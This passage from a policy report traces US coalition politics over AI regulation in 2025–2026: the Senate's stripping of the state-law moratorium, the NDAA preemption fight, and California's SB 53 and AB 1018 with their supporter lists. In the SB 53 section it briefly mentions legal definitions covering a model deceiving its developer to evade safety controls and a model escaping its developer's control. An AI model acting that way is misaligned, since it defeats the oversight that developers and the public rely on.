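Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns for children's safety online, announced a separate letter from 77 groups. Its partners were the children's advocacy group Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance, and Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice.

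### Broadband money and a deal that lasted a day

The budget package was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. To satisfy the rule, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply, accepted the change, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

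The condition gave opponents a new argument. Cruz's version set aside $500 million for AI, but advocacy groups warned that a state with AI laws could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts. On 25 June, Demand Progress sent its letter again, this time to the Senate and with almost the same signatories, and called the condition "budgetary blackmail".

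State officials also objected. Forty attorneys general had written in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. Another letter came from 260 state lawmakers, of whom 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that promotes AI safeguards, helped organise it, along with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. With this letter, groups close to the safety camp reached Republicans who were unlikely to read one from Demand Progress.

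Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn hoped the deal would help her own Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee.

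The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written specifically for AI burdens them by design. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published an analysis of the problem that same night, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) described the compromise as worse than the original. Groups also warned a senator from Tennessee that the state's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, would probably fail the test.

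Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening and filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, to strike the whole provision. The amendment passed at about four the next morning, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

### Who moved the votes

The ban came closer to surviving than the 99–1 vote suggests. On Monday morning it seemed to have enough votes, since Republicans held 53 seats and could keep it without Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky, who had already objected. Blackburn's defection brought the Senate to an unofficial 50–50, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave the amendment a majority. The other Republicans, including Cruz, seem to have voted for the amendment because they had already lost. Even Tillis may not have cared much about the ban, since he was voting against every amendment on principle, according to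 the post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*.

Nguyen gives most of the credit to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer. They spent Monday attacking the ban on air as "AI amnesty". Davis claims that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she left the deal, while Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse the ban at one in the morning, but he never did, so wavering Republicans could not point to his support if they voted for it.

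Much of this account comes from Bannon and Davis, who had reason to claim the victory. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon changed her mind. But Republican staff members and technology lobbyists told Nguyen much the same story, and so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who could have claimed some credit for his own organisation. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits a wider group of conservatives, including Republican governors and the Heritage Foundation, an influential think tank. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that opponents of the ban also planned to buy advertising in right-wing media, on Newsmax and Fox News's streaming service.

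Advocacy groups probably helped Blackburn see that the exemptions were ineffective, though nobody outside her office can say whether that mattered more than Bannon's call. It is harder to find a role for cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety groups, because the organisations on Demand Progress's list have most of their influence with Democrats, who were likely to oppose this provision of a Trump bill anyway. Fear of catastrophe did not decide the matter either. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, written by a supporter of AI safety, says the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with" the dangers that worried him most.

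### The defence bill

After the vote, the Trump administration reportedly planned to include preemption in its AI Action Plan. In response, Demand Progress and its allies wrote to Trump on 23 July that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium".

On 17 November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) reprints the interview. In the same article, Punchbowl noted that leaders avoid additions that would lose the bill votes, and that some moderate Democrats were interested in a federal AI law that overrides state laws, as long as the federal standard came first. Several conservative Republicans took the same view. So people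 could oppose a ban on state laws that came with no federal standard and still support other kinds of preemption.

Trump, who had said little in June, called for "one Federal Standard" on 18 November, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. The next day, Demand Progress sent congressional leaders a letter with 255 signatories, well over a hundred more than in the summer. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) reuses much of the earlier text, including the sentence that ranges from rental prices to biological weapons. New signatories included the AI Now Institute, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group founded that year. ARI did not sign this letter but was working on others.

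State lawmakers signed a letter opposing preemption of state AI laws in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Chris MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, published by ARI, counts over 290 signatories, though his figures by party (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) add up to 280. Those figures include 47 more Democrats and 27 fewer Republicans than in June. Trump's public support for preemption may have made some Republicans reluctant to sign. The number of attorneys general signing letters against preemption also fell, from 40 in May to 36, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

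EFF, the digital-rights group that had offered SB 1047 conditional support, sent its own letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) hosted a letter from faith leaders, signed by many rabbis, a representative of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, and Mat Staver, the founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel. A supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose any preemption language in the defence bill, and Senator Ed Markey (2025) urged fellow Democrats to vote against the whole bill.

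Republican leaders left preemption out of the final text in December, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. Because the provision never came to a vote, it is hard to tell whose pressure mattered. The letters did at least warn the leaders that they would lose votes by adding it.

### Same camps, different letters

The table compares five of the joint letters from 2025. The numbers of AI ethics groups are approximate and include civil-rights, privacy, women's and disability organisations.

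| Date | Organisers | Signatories | AI safety groups | AI ethics groups | Social conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | 142 | ARI, Encode | about 30, including the DAIR Institute and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | none |
| 25 June | Demand Progress | 143 | ARI, Encode | the same groups | none |
| 27 June | Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media, Young People's Alliance | about 140 | Encode | a few, including the NAACP | several, including the Institute for Family Studies |
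| 30 June | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, ARI | over 130 | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | about 10, including the NAACP and Data & Society | several, including the Institute for Family Studies |
| 19 November | Demand Progress | 255 | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | about 40, including AI Now and the DAIR Institute | no national group |

AI ethics and AI safety groups signed the same letters. Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute, which had criticised the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023, signed alongside Encode and ARI. But at most three of the signatories were safety groups, and neither ARI nor Encode is a typical one. ARI works on many kinds of AI safeguards, and Encode began as a campaign against biased algorithms. The Center for AI Safety signed none of the five letters.

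The letters divide by party politics rather than between AI ethics and AI safety groups. Demand Progress gathered signatories on the left for letters that name algorithmic discrimination as something states should prevent. Encode and its partners brought in social conservatives with letters about children, which mention neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk. Leaving out both topics let the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, sign the same letter. Encode signed all five letters, and ARI, Data & Society and Demand Progress each signed at least one of each kind.

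In a July letter that went beyond opposing the ban, Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, told congressional leaders what they thought "AI safety" should mean. They wanted audits, tests before and after release, liability for developers, protection for whistleblowers, and a right to an explanation and human review when AI makes important decisions about people. AI Now signed the letter. It includes demands from both camps, which suggests that they could agree on more than opposing the ban, although the word "discrimination" does not appear even in this letter.

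### The conservative partners

Conservatives had their own reasons to fight the ban. In her statement on leaving the deal, Blackburn warned that technology companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Nicky Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes ARI's MacKenzie as saying that Hawley was among the first lawmakers to want the proposal defeated. Bannon objected to AI "driven by four people" and counted Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, among them, though Amodei had criticised the ban in the *New York Times*.

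Religion brings some conservatives close to the AI safety camp. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing else should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls trying to build something greater than the human mind "blasphemous". An AI safety researcher would put it differently, but might well share the wish that nobody build such a thing. The two camps also overlap somewhat on policy. Hawley and a Democratic colleague, for example, have proposed an AI risk-evaluation programme in the Department of Energy.

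Other conservatives care more about family life. In a *National Review* article reprinted by Point of View as *AI Threat to Children*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies objects to software that replaces a therapist, priest or friend. In the same article, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute calls Trump's base "a cornerstone of this movement". That description is unlikely to have reassured AI ethics advocates who already doubted the safety camp's commitment to civil rights.

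These partners differ most from the civil-rights groups on discrimination law. Blackburn and Davis complain that technology companies unfairly suppress conservative opinions, while civil-rights groups complain about software that rejects black applicants or disabled tenants more often than others. The civil-rights groups want companies to answer for unequal outcomes even if nobody intended them, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability. Laws on algorithmic discrimination rely heavily on this idea, because software can produce biased results without anyone intending it. Many conservatives reject it as a step towards racial quotas. The Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the policy book of Project 2025, urged Congress to abolish this liability, and in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

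Some of the partners would not want to be associated with each other. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that signed the three Demand Progress letters in the table, has long listed Liberty Counsel as a hate group for its campaigns against gay rights.

Blackburn, the ban's leading Republican opponent, made a deal with Cruz that exempted laws on child safety and likenesses, but not laws on discrimination or frontier models. For about a day, she was ready to let the main laws supported by AI ethics and AI safety groups lapse for five years to protect her own priorities. She withdrew because she doubted that the exemptions would hold, and she might have kept to the deal if they had been better.

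Some people in the safety debate opposed allying with the populists. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued that it is risky to empower them because of "current, incidental commitments". He expected them to understand AI less well than the technology investors and officials around Trump, and to drive safety-relevant work into secrecy. Leicht preferred a bargain with those officials, in which safety advocates would accept federal preemption in return for rules on frontier safety. This would have left the civil-rights groups' state laws unprotected. The right also remained divided. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and other free-market groups were still asking Congress to temporarily preempt state AI laws.

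### Results on the five tests

- *Breadth:* clearly passed. The Demand Progress letter alone grew from 142 names to 255, and other letters brought in social conservatives, rabbis and hundreds of state officials. The safety camp, however, was represented by only a few organisations.
- *Reciprocity:* open. Everyone was defending all state AI laws at once, so neither camp had to support a particular bill of the other's. The July letter comes closest, because Encode and AI Now both put their names to rules on testing and on automated decisions.
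- *Cost:* open. Congress did not offer either camp a deal that would have protected its own laws and sacrificed its partner's. Leicht's bargain would have been such an offer to the safety camp, but it was a commentator's proposal. A letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) on 2 December did rule out accepting preemption in return for federal protection of AI whistleblowers. Its signatories were partly protecting their own interests, though, since whistleblowers have less to report when there are fewer laws to break.
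- *Shared content:* partly passed, in letters only. Demand Progress's signatories mentioned both discrimination and biological weapons, and the July letter listed concrete demands from both camps. None of this was legislation that anybody could enforce.
- *Persistence:* open. Fewer than five months passed between the Senate vote and Scalise's announcement, and the groups spent part of that time guarding against the AI Action Plan. The executive order followed within weeks of the defence-bill fight, and in 2026 the Great American AI Act brought preemption back to Congress.

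## California's SB 53 and AB 1018: two bills, two lists of supporters

In September 2025, between the two fights in Congress, California's legislature considered a bill from each camp in the same week. SB 53, by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, required the largest AI developers to publish how they guard against catastrophe. AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers to test decision software for bias, and the companies and agencies using it to tell people when it helped make an important decision about them. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of the month. AB 1018 never passed the Senate and died when the session ended in August 2026.

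Seven organisations registered support for both SB 53 and AB 1018, and none of them is an AI safety group. In the letters to Congress, both camps had only to defend whatever laws the states might pass. In Sacramento, each organisation had to decide whether to register support for a particular bill from the other camp.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 follows the June 2025 report of the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection call the bill "very light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), their analysis for a hearing on 11 September. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

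SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework. Each company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects its models from theft, whether outsiders check its work, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The state sets no standard for any of this, so a company could publish a weak framework and still comply. But it must follow what it publishes, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

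With each new frontier model, the company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments, including how involved outside evaluators were. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts as a critical safety incident if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. Employees who work on such risks can take their concerns to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

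SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition does not include discrimination. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office on the bill's passage, SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

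Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and SB 53 revived the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. A 14-member consortium is to plan the cluster once the legislature provides money. Three seats go to labour organisations and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest advocates. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models had no seats for these groups. The gain is modest, though, because the consortium will have no say over what AI developers do.

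SB 53 was stronger in July, when it was before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs. An earlier edition of the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, sets out amendments that would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. In early September the legislature dropped the audits to answer opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who include most outside testers. Developers would have to report the theft of a model only if it caused death or injury, and cities and counties could no longer make their own rules on frontier models. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

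Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, registered support for SB 53. The company told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and its rivals already did, and that without a law, competition might lead them to do less. No company gave AB 1018 similar support.

### What AB 1018 would have required

AB 1018 dealt with software that scores, ranks or classifies people. The July 2025 version covered decisions on jobs, housing, schooling, health care, credit, insurance, government benefits, bail and sentencing, among other things. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes it in detail.

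Under AB 1018, a company selling software that scores rental applicants, for example, would have had to measure the scores' accuracy and whether they were likely to put any protected group at a disadvantage before selling it. An independent auditor would have checked that the company had followed the law. The landlord would have received the test results with the software and would have had to tell applicants that it was in use. After turning someone down, the landlord would have had to explain what part the score played and which personal information went into it. The applicant could then have corrected mistakes in that information and appealed. The attorney general, the state's Civil Rights Department and some local prosecutors could have brought cases, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

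Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms for discrimination, told CalMatters (2025) that the notice mattered because people can't contest a decision if they don't know they lost an apartment because of software. But she doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

Like Wiener, Bauer-Kahan made large concessions to keep her bill alive. In July she agreed to delete people's right to opt out of automated decisions, let companies post one general notice instead of writing to each applicant beforehand, drop audits of the organisations that use the software, and delay audits of developers until 2030. On 5 September she exempted generative AI, which CalMatters said might free the major AI companies from the bill altogether.

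That exemption weakens the argument that catastrophic and everyday harms have the same source, because by September the two bills covered mostly different organisations. SB 53 covered a handful of AI laboratories, while AB 1018 covered employers, landlords, insurers, hospitals, public agencies and the firms that sell them software.

### Who signed what

The figures for SB 53 come from the committee's September analysis, and those for AB 1018 from the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), which lists positions as of 8 September. The SB 53 list has 56 lines, but Encode appears on three of them under different names. The counts by type are approximate because some groups fit in more than one row and others are hard to classify.

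| | SB 53 | AB 1018 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 54 | 57 |
| Supporters on both lists | 7 | 7 |
| AI safety groups | about 15 | 0 |
| Trade unions | 3 | 9 |
| Racial-justice, fair-housing and legal-aid groups | 0 | about 12 |
| Opponents, including those asking for amendments | 9 | about 84 |

The seven groups on both lists are the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, TechEquity Action, Economic Security California Action, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and the Tech Oversight Project, which signed in support of SB 53 as Tech Oversight California. All seven meet this report's definition of a linking group. Most work on labour, privacy or the power of technology companies, and Common Sense Media works on children's safety.

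The imbalance is clearest among the sponsors. SEIU California and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on how the technology industry affects housing and work, sponsored AB 1018, and both were supporting SB 53 by July. Of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode, Economic Security and the Secure AI Project (an AI safety group), only Economic Security supported AB 1018.

The ethics groups TechEquity and Oakland Privacy, which work on harm that technology does now, supported SB 53, a law about catastrophic risks from AI. So did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights. But no AI safety group registered support for AB 1018, which would require testing rental software for bias.

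That support was limited, because the racial-justice, fair-housing and legal-aid groups were not on SB 53's list of supporters. They include the Greenlining Institute, Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area and Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California. These groups would bring a case if an algorithm turned away black tenants, but they seem to have had no part in the frontier AI bill.

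### The same reasons, or different ones?

The Secure AI Project wrote to the committee in July with a coalition that staff describe as "technology equity advocacy groups". Their letter follows the recommendations of Newsom's working group one by one, and the dangers it names are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Only one paragraph, about giving universities and start-ups access to computing power, concerns fairness. In this letter, the equity groups adopted the safety camp's case unchanged and did not ask for their own to be included.

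In a September letter to Newsom, Tech Oversight California, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Center for Digital Democracy argued mainly from the example of social media, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*. They wrote that policymakers had failed to foresee the harm from social media 15 years earlier. They argued that the public needed to know that technology companies' most advanced models were safe, because the companies were now building them into services that millions of young people already used.

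This is a reasonable argument for transparency but a slightly odd one for SB 53, whose risk assessments cover weapons, crime and loss of control. A chatbot that harms individual teenagers would not normally trigger an incident report. The signatories may have valued the law as a precedent, because once a state can make developers publish one kind of safety plan, it is easier to ask for another. If so, they and the safety groups wanted the same text for different purposes, which would fit Stix and Maas's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement.

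The endorsements that Wiener's office collected came mostly from researchers and founders of technology companies, along with Common Sense Media and the philanthropic Omidyar Network. None of these endorsements mentions discrimination. AB 1018's sponsors and their allies told the Senate about lenders whose models were twice as likely to deny black applicants as white ones with the same finances. They called generative AI "a new piece of the puzzle" and pointed out that decision software was much older. Some organisations belonged to both campaigns, but each campaign kept to its own subject.

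### A broader list than SB 1047's

SB 53 started with a wider range of supporters than SB 1047 had in the spring of 2024. AI safety groups, technology firms and investors made up almost all of the 41 names on SB 1047's list that April, but only about two fifths of SB 53's list. Oakland Privacy, which in 2024 would support SB 1047 only with amendments, supported SB 53 outright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had taken the same conditional position on SB 1047, but it did not register a position on SB 53 or AB 1018 in 2025.

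SB 53's newcomers also joined earlier than the actors and women's groups that backed SB 1047, who wrote to the governor after the legislature had finished amending the text. By mid-July 2025, while the committee was still amending SB 53, the bill had 38 supporters, including TechEquity, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and SEIU. Sixteen more had joined by September, and none had left. About nine of the sixteen work mainly with children, young people, parents or schools. The others include the state labour federation, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute.

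Several of SB 1047's most prominent late supporters are missing from SB 53's list, including the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, whose California branch does appear on AB 1018's list. Their absence fits the sceptics' suspicion that neither group had much interest in frontier models. It is weak evidence, because in 2024 both had written to the governor rather than to a committee, and they may have helped in other ways in 2025. The labour federation and the family group ParentsTogether, which also backed SB 1047 late, did register support for SB 53.

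The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, is also missing from the list of supporters. Its absence probably doesn't mean the group had stopped caring about catastrophic risk.

### Innocent explanations

An organisation's absence from a list of supporters is weak evidence of its views. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the DAIR Institute, the best-known organisations in the ethics camp, are on neither list, but that does not mean they were indifferent to algorithmic discrimination. They are national research and advocacy organisations, and AB 1018 was only one state bill.

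Many safety groups are even less involved in state politics. Redwood Research and Apart Research study how AI models behave, and have no obvious reason to employ someone who follows landlord and tenant law, just as a fair-housing group has no obvious reason to employ someone who follows biological weapons policy. Legislators may also give little weight to a letter from an organisation with no experience of the subject, so writing one can seem pointless.

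A bill's sponsors usually recruit many of its supporters by drafting a letter and asking groups they know to sign it, so a list of supporters partly reflects the sponsors' contacts. AB 1018's list has the same 57 names in July and September, which suggests that its sponsors gathered their coalition once and then turned to lobbying. The safety groups may be missing from the list because the sponsors never asked them.

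The timing of the amendments could also have distorted the lists. Both bills changed on 5 September, and the privacy committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53. The late changes could explain why a list shows a group's old position, but they do little to explain why safety groups were already missing from AB 1018's list in July.

None of these explanations accounts very well for the lopsided support. SEIU and TechEquity campaigned for AB 1018 all summer and still supported SB 53. Encode's lack of support for AB 1018 is the hardest to explain innocently. It had the staff and expertise to support the bill, since it lobbies in Sacramento and began as a campaign against biased algorithms. It was busy sponsoring SB 53 and had just helped organise the resistance to the moratorium in Congress, but a letter of support takes only an afternoon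 to write, and AB 1018's sponsors had already supported Encode's bill.

When AB 1018 stalled, Raji told CalMatters, "It's disappointing this isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time." She named no organisations and put much of the blame on corporate influence, so it is unclear whether she meant the safety groups.

### The opponents had no trouble cooperating

The supporters of SB 53, the safety camp's bill, and AB 1018, the ethics camp's bill, overlapped very little. But of the nine organisations that opposed SB 53 outright or wanted it amended, eight also opposed AB 1018. These eight include the California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association.

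The Chamber of Progress made the same complaint about SB 53 that it had made about SB 1047, telling the privacy committee that the bill would make companies prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". It also opposed AB 1018, even though that bill was about demonstrable harms such as biased lending.

The California Chamber of Commerce made similar requests on both bills. It asked that companies get 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them. It also wanted state law to override local rules, and got this in SB 53. On AB 1018, it also argued that compulsory audits would give the few existing auditors a monopoly and let them charge what they liked.

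The University of California supported SB 53, which would place CalCompute within the university if possible, but opposed AB 1018. UC Health, its hospital system, expected AB 1018 to cost $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that.

### Why one became law and the other stalled

As the university's position suggests, the most likely reason for the different outcomes is that AB 1018 would have burdened many more organizations. SB 53 required a few rich companies to publish documents, and most of them already published something similar. AB 1018 would have affected thousands of offices, and hospitals, banks, insurers, school administrators, staffing agencies and the state itself all had reason to worry. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, estimated the cost at up to $300 million a year and warned that courts might lose the software they use to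 assess defendants before trial. The number of registered opponents rose from about 65 in July to about 84 in September.

Some of those estimates are hard to reconcile with the state technology department's conclusion in May, reported by CalMatters, that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. If the department was right, AB 1018 should have cost the agencies almost nothing. Bauer-Kahan said the estimates had surprised her.

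AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50–16 in June and the Senate Judiciary Committee 11–2 in July. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity believed it could have passed in September, although she had never seen so many lobbyists trying to defeat an AI bill. But Newsom had not agreed to sign it. Unlike AB 1018, SB 53 carried out the advice of experts he had chosen himself, which made a veto awkward.

On 12 September Bauer-Kahan announced that she would pause AB 1018 until 2026 to talk to the governor's office and other interested parties. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update*, she called the pause "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians".

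The next day, according to LegiList's *AB 1018*, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file "at the request of Senator Wiener". The request was probably a formality, even though Wiener was the author of the safety camp's bill and AB 1018 was the ethics camp's. A member of the Assembly can't make requests on the Senate floor, so Bauer-Kahan needed a senator to do it for her, and she had already announced the pause. Wiener had also voted for AB 1018 in the Judiciary Committee two months earlier. The two legislators seem to have got on better than their lists of supporters suggest, since Bauer-Kahan's committee had passed SB 53 by 10 votes to none and had tried to add audits to it.

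Endorsements from safety groups probably could not have saved AB 1018. The bill already had more supporters than SB 53, including the state's largest unions, and a letter from a group such as Redwood Research would hardly have changed the minds of hospitals and courts. The safety groups' silence therefore did less harm, but they also had little to lose by writing, since they had few ties to the bill's opponents.

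### The bill that came back

Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 in August 2026 in a much reduced form, without the audits or the duty to test for bias. The text of 28 August, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), would have required developers to give their customers little more than instructions and technical information. Organisations would have had to explain a decision only to people it went against, and would have had 30 days to do so instead of five. The bill no longer covered bail and sentencing, although several criminal-justice reform groups had supported the earlier version.

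People could still have learned that software was used to judge them and appealed, but the developer would no longer have had to check for discrimination before selling the product. Individual notices are a poor substitute for that check, because a rejected tenant can spot a wrong income in her own file but can't tell from it that the software rejects black applicants more often than white ones.

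Business groups still opposed the bill. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but objected to a new set of rules just for California. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in its floor alert that the bill still covered software that only assists a human decision-maker. It wanted the law limited to tools that replace human decision-makers, which would have let companies avoid most of the duties by having an employee approve each result.

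The bill was ready for a vote by 30 August, a day before the session ended. It did not pass, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)* lists it as dead. Bauer-Kahan had also introduced versions in 2023 and 2024, so four years of attempts had produced no general law on automated decisions.

### A law against firing by software

The ethics side did get a narrower bill through the legislature in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems. Shortly before it passed, he removed workers' right to appeal automated decisions and a ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotional state. The bill still required employers to give 30 days' notice before using such a system. Newsom vetoed it that autumn anyway.

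McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsor. The federation was one of the seven organisations that had supported both SB 53 and AB 1018. Wiener voted for the bill in the Senate's privacy committee.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe the bill's rules in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. An employer may not discipline or fire someone solely because software recommends it, and the three writers know of no other American state with such a ban. If the employer relies mainly on software, a person has to corroborate the result, and the worker gets a notice and can ask what data the employer used. Employers also may not use software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights, for instance under labour law, and then punish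 them for it.

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, the last possible day, despite opposition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027. He also signed AB 1883, which restricts using workplace surveillance tools to read workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. This restores part of what McNerney had cut from SB 7. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) counts both laws as victories for the Electronic Frontier Foundation and credits its "labor partners" with championing them.

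Unions therefore won for employees what a coalition of 57 organisations had not won for tenants, patients and borrowers. That gives AI ethics groups in California a strong reason to seek labour allies first. Safety groups have less to offer them, unless they bring money or influence with legislators whom the unions can't reach.

### Audits, the demand both camps share

SB 53 and AB 1018 both at one point required independent audits from 2030, but neither kept the requirement. In 2024, Arnold and Toner used audits as their example of what the camps could jointly demand, so one might have expected the camps to campaign together to restore them.

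The legislature later returned to audits, though it isn't clear that either camp prompted this. In *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, Webster (2026) reported in June 2026 on McNerney's SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, two bills to set standards for independent assessments of AI systems and models. Both have become law. Such standards could serve both camps, but they are weaker than the audit requirements that the two earlier bills once contained.

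The positions of AI ethics and AI safety groups on the two laws are uncertain, so the laws can't count as evidence that the groups cooperated. They show that legislators were willing to treat auditing as one subject, although the advocacy groups had pursued it in separate bills the year before.

### Results on the five tests

- *Breadth:* passed for SB 53. Unions, privacy groups, parents' organisations and TechEquity supported it while the legislature could still change the text, which is earlier than SB 1047's newcomers arrived. Racial-justice, fair-housing and legal-aid groups did not join.
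- *Reciprocity:* failed on the safety side and partly passed on the ethics side. Both of AB 1018's sponsors supported SB 53, but no AI safety group registered support for AB 1018. Limited staff and expertise may excuse most of the safety groups, though hardly Encode.
- *Cost:* open. Nobody offered either camp a deal at the other's expense, and Wiener's part in shelving AB 1018 is no sign of one. SEIU and TechEquity helped a bill that was competing with theirs for the governor's attention, but there is no evidence that this hurt them.
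- *Shared content:* barely passed. SB 53 gives labour and public-interest advocates six of the 14 seats on a body that will plan CalCompute. Its enforceable duties all concern catastrophic risk. AB 1018 contained nothing that the safety camp had asked for, apart from audits, which it lost.
- *Persistence:* partly passed. Encode, Economic Security, SEIU and the ironworkers all supported a second frontier bill a year after the veto of the first, but SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women did not register. The federal threat to state AI laws hung over the whole period, so the groups still had a common opponent in Washington.

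## Youth and child-safety groups between the camps

Encode began as an AI ethics group but now works mainly on catastrophic risk and on children. It sponsored SB 53 but never registered support for AB 1018. Harm to children has become the easiest subject for the two camps to work on together, because a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself is both a present harm and a safety failure by a leading AI company. In 2026, a Utah bill combined child-protection and frontier-safety duties. The same year, Common Sense Media, the largest of the children's groups, made a deal with OpenAI that other child-safety advocates attacked.

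### From bail algorithms to frontier models

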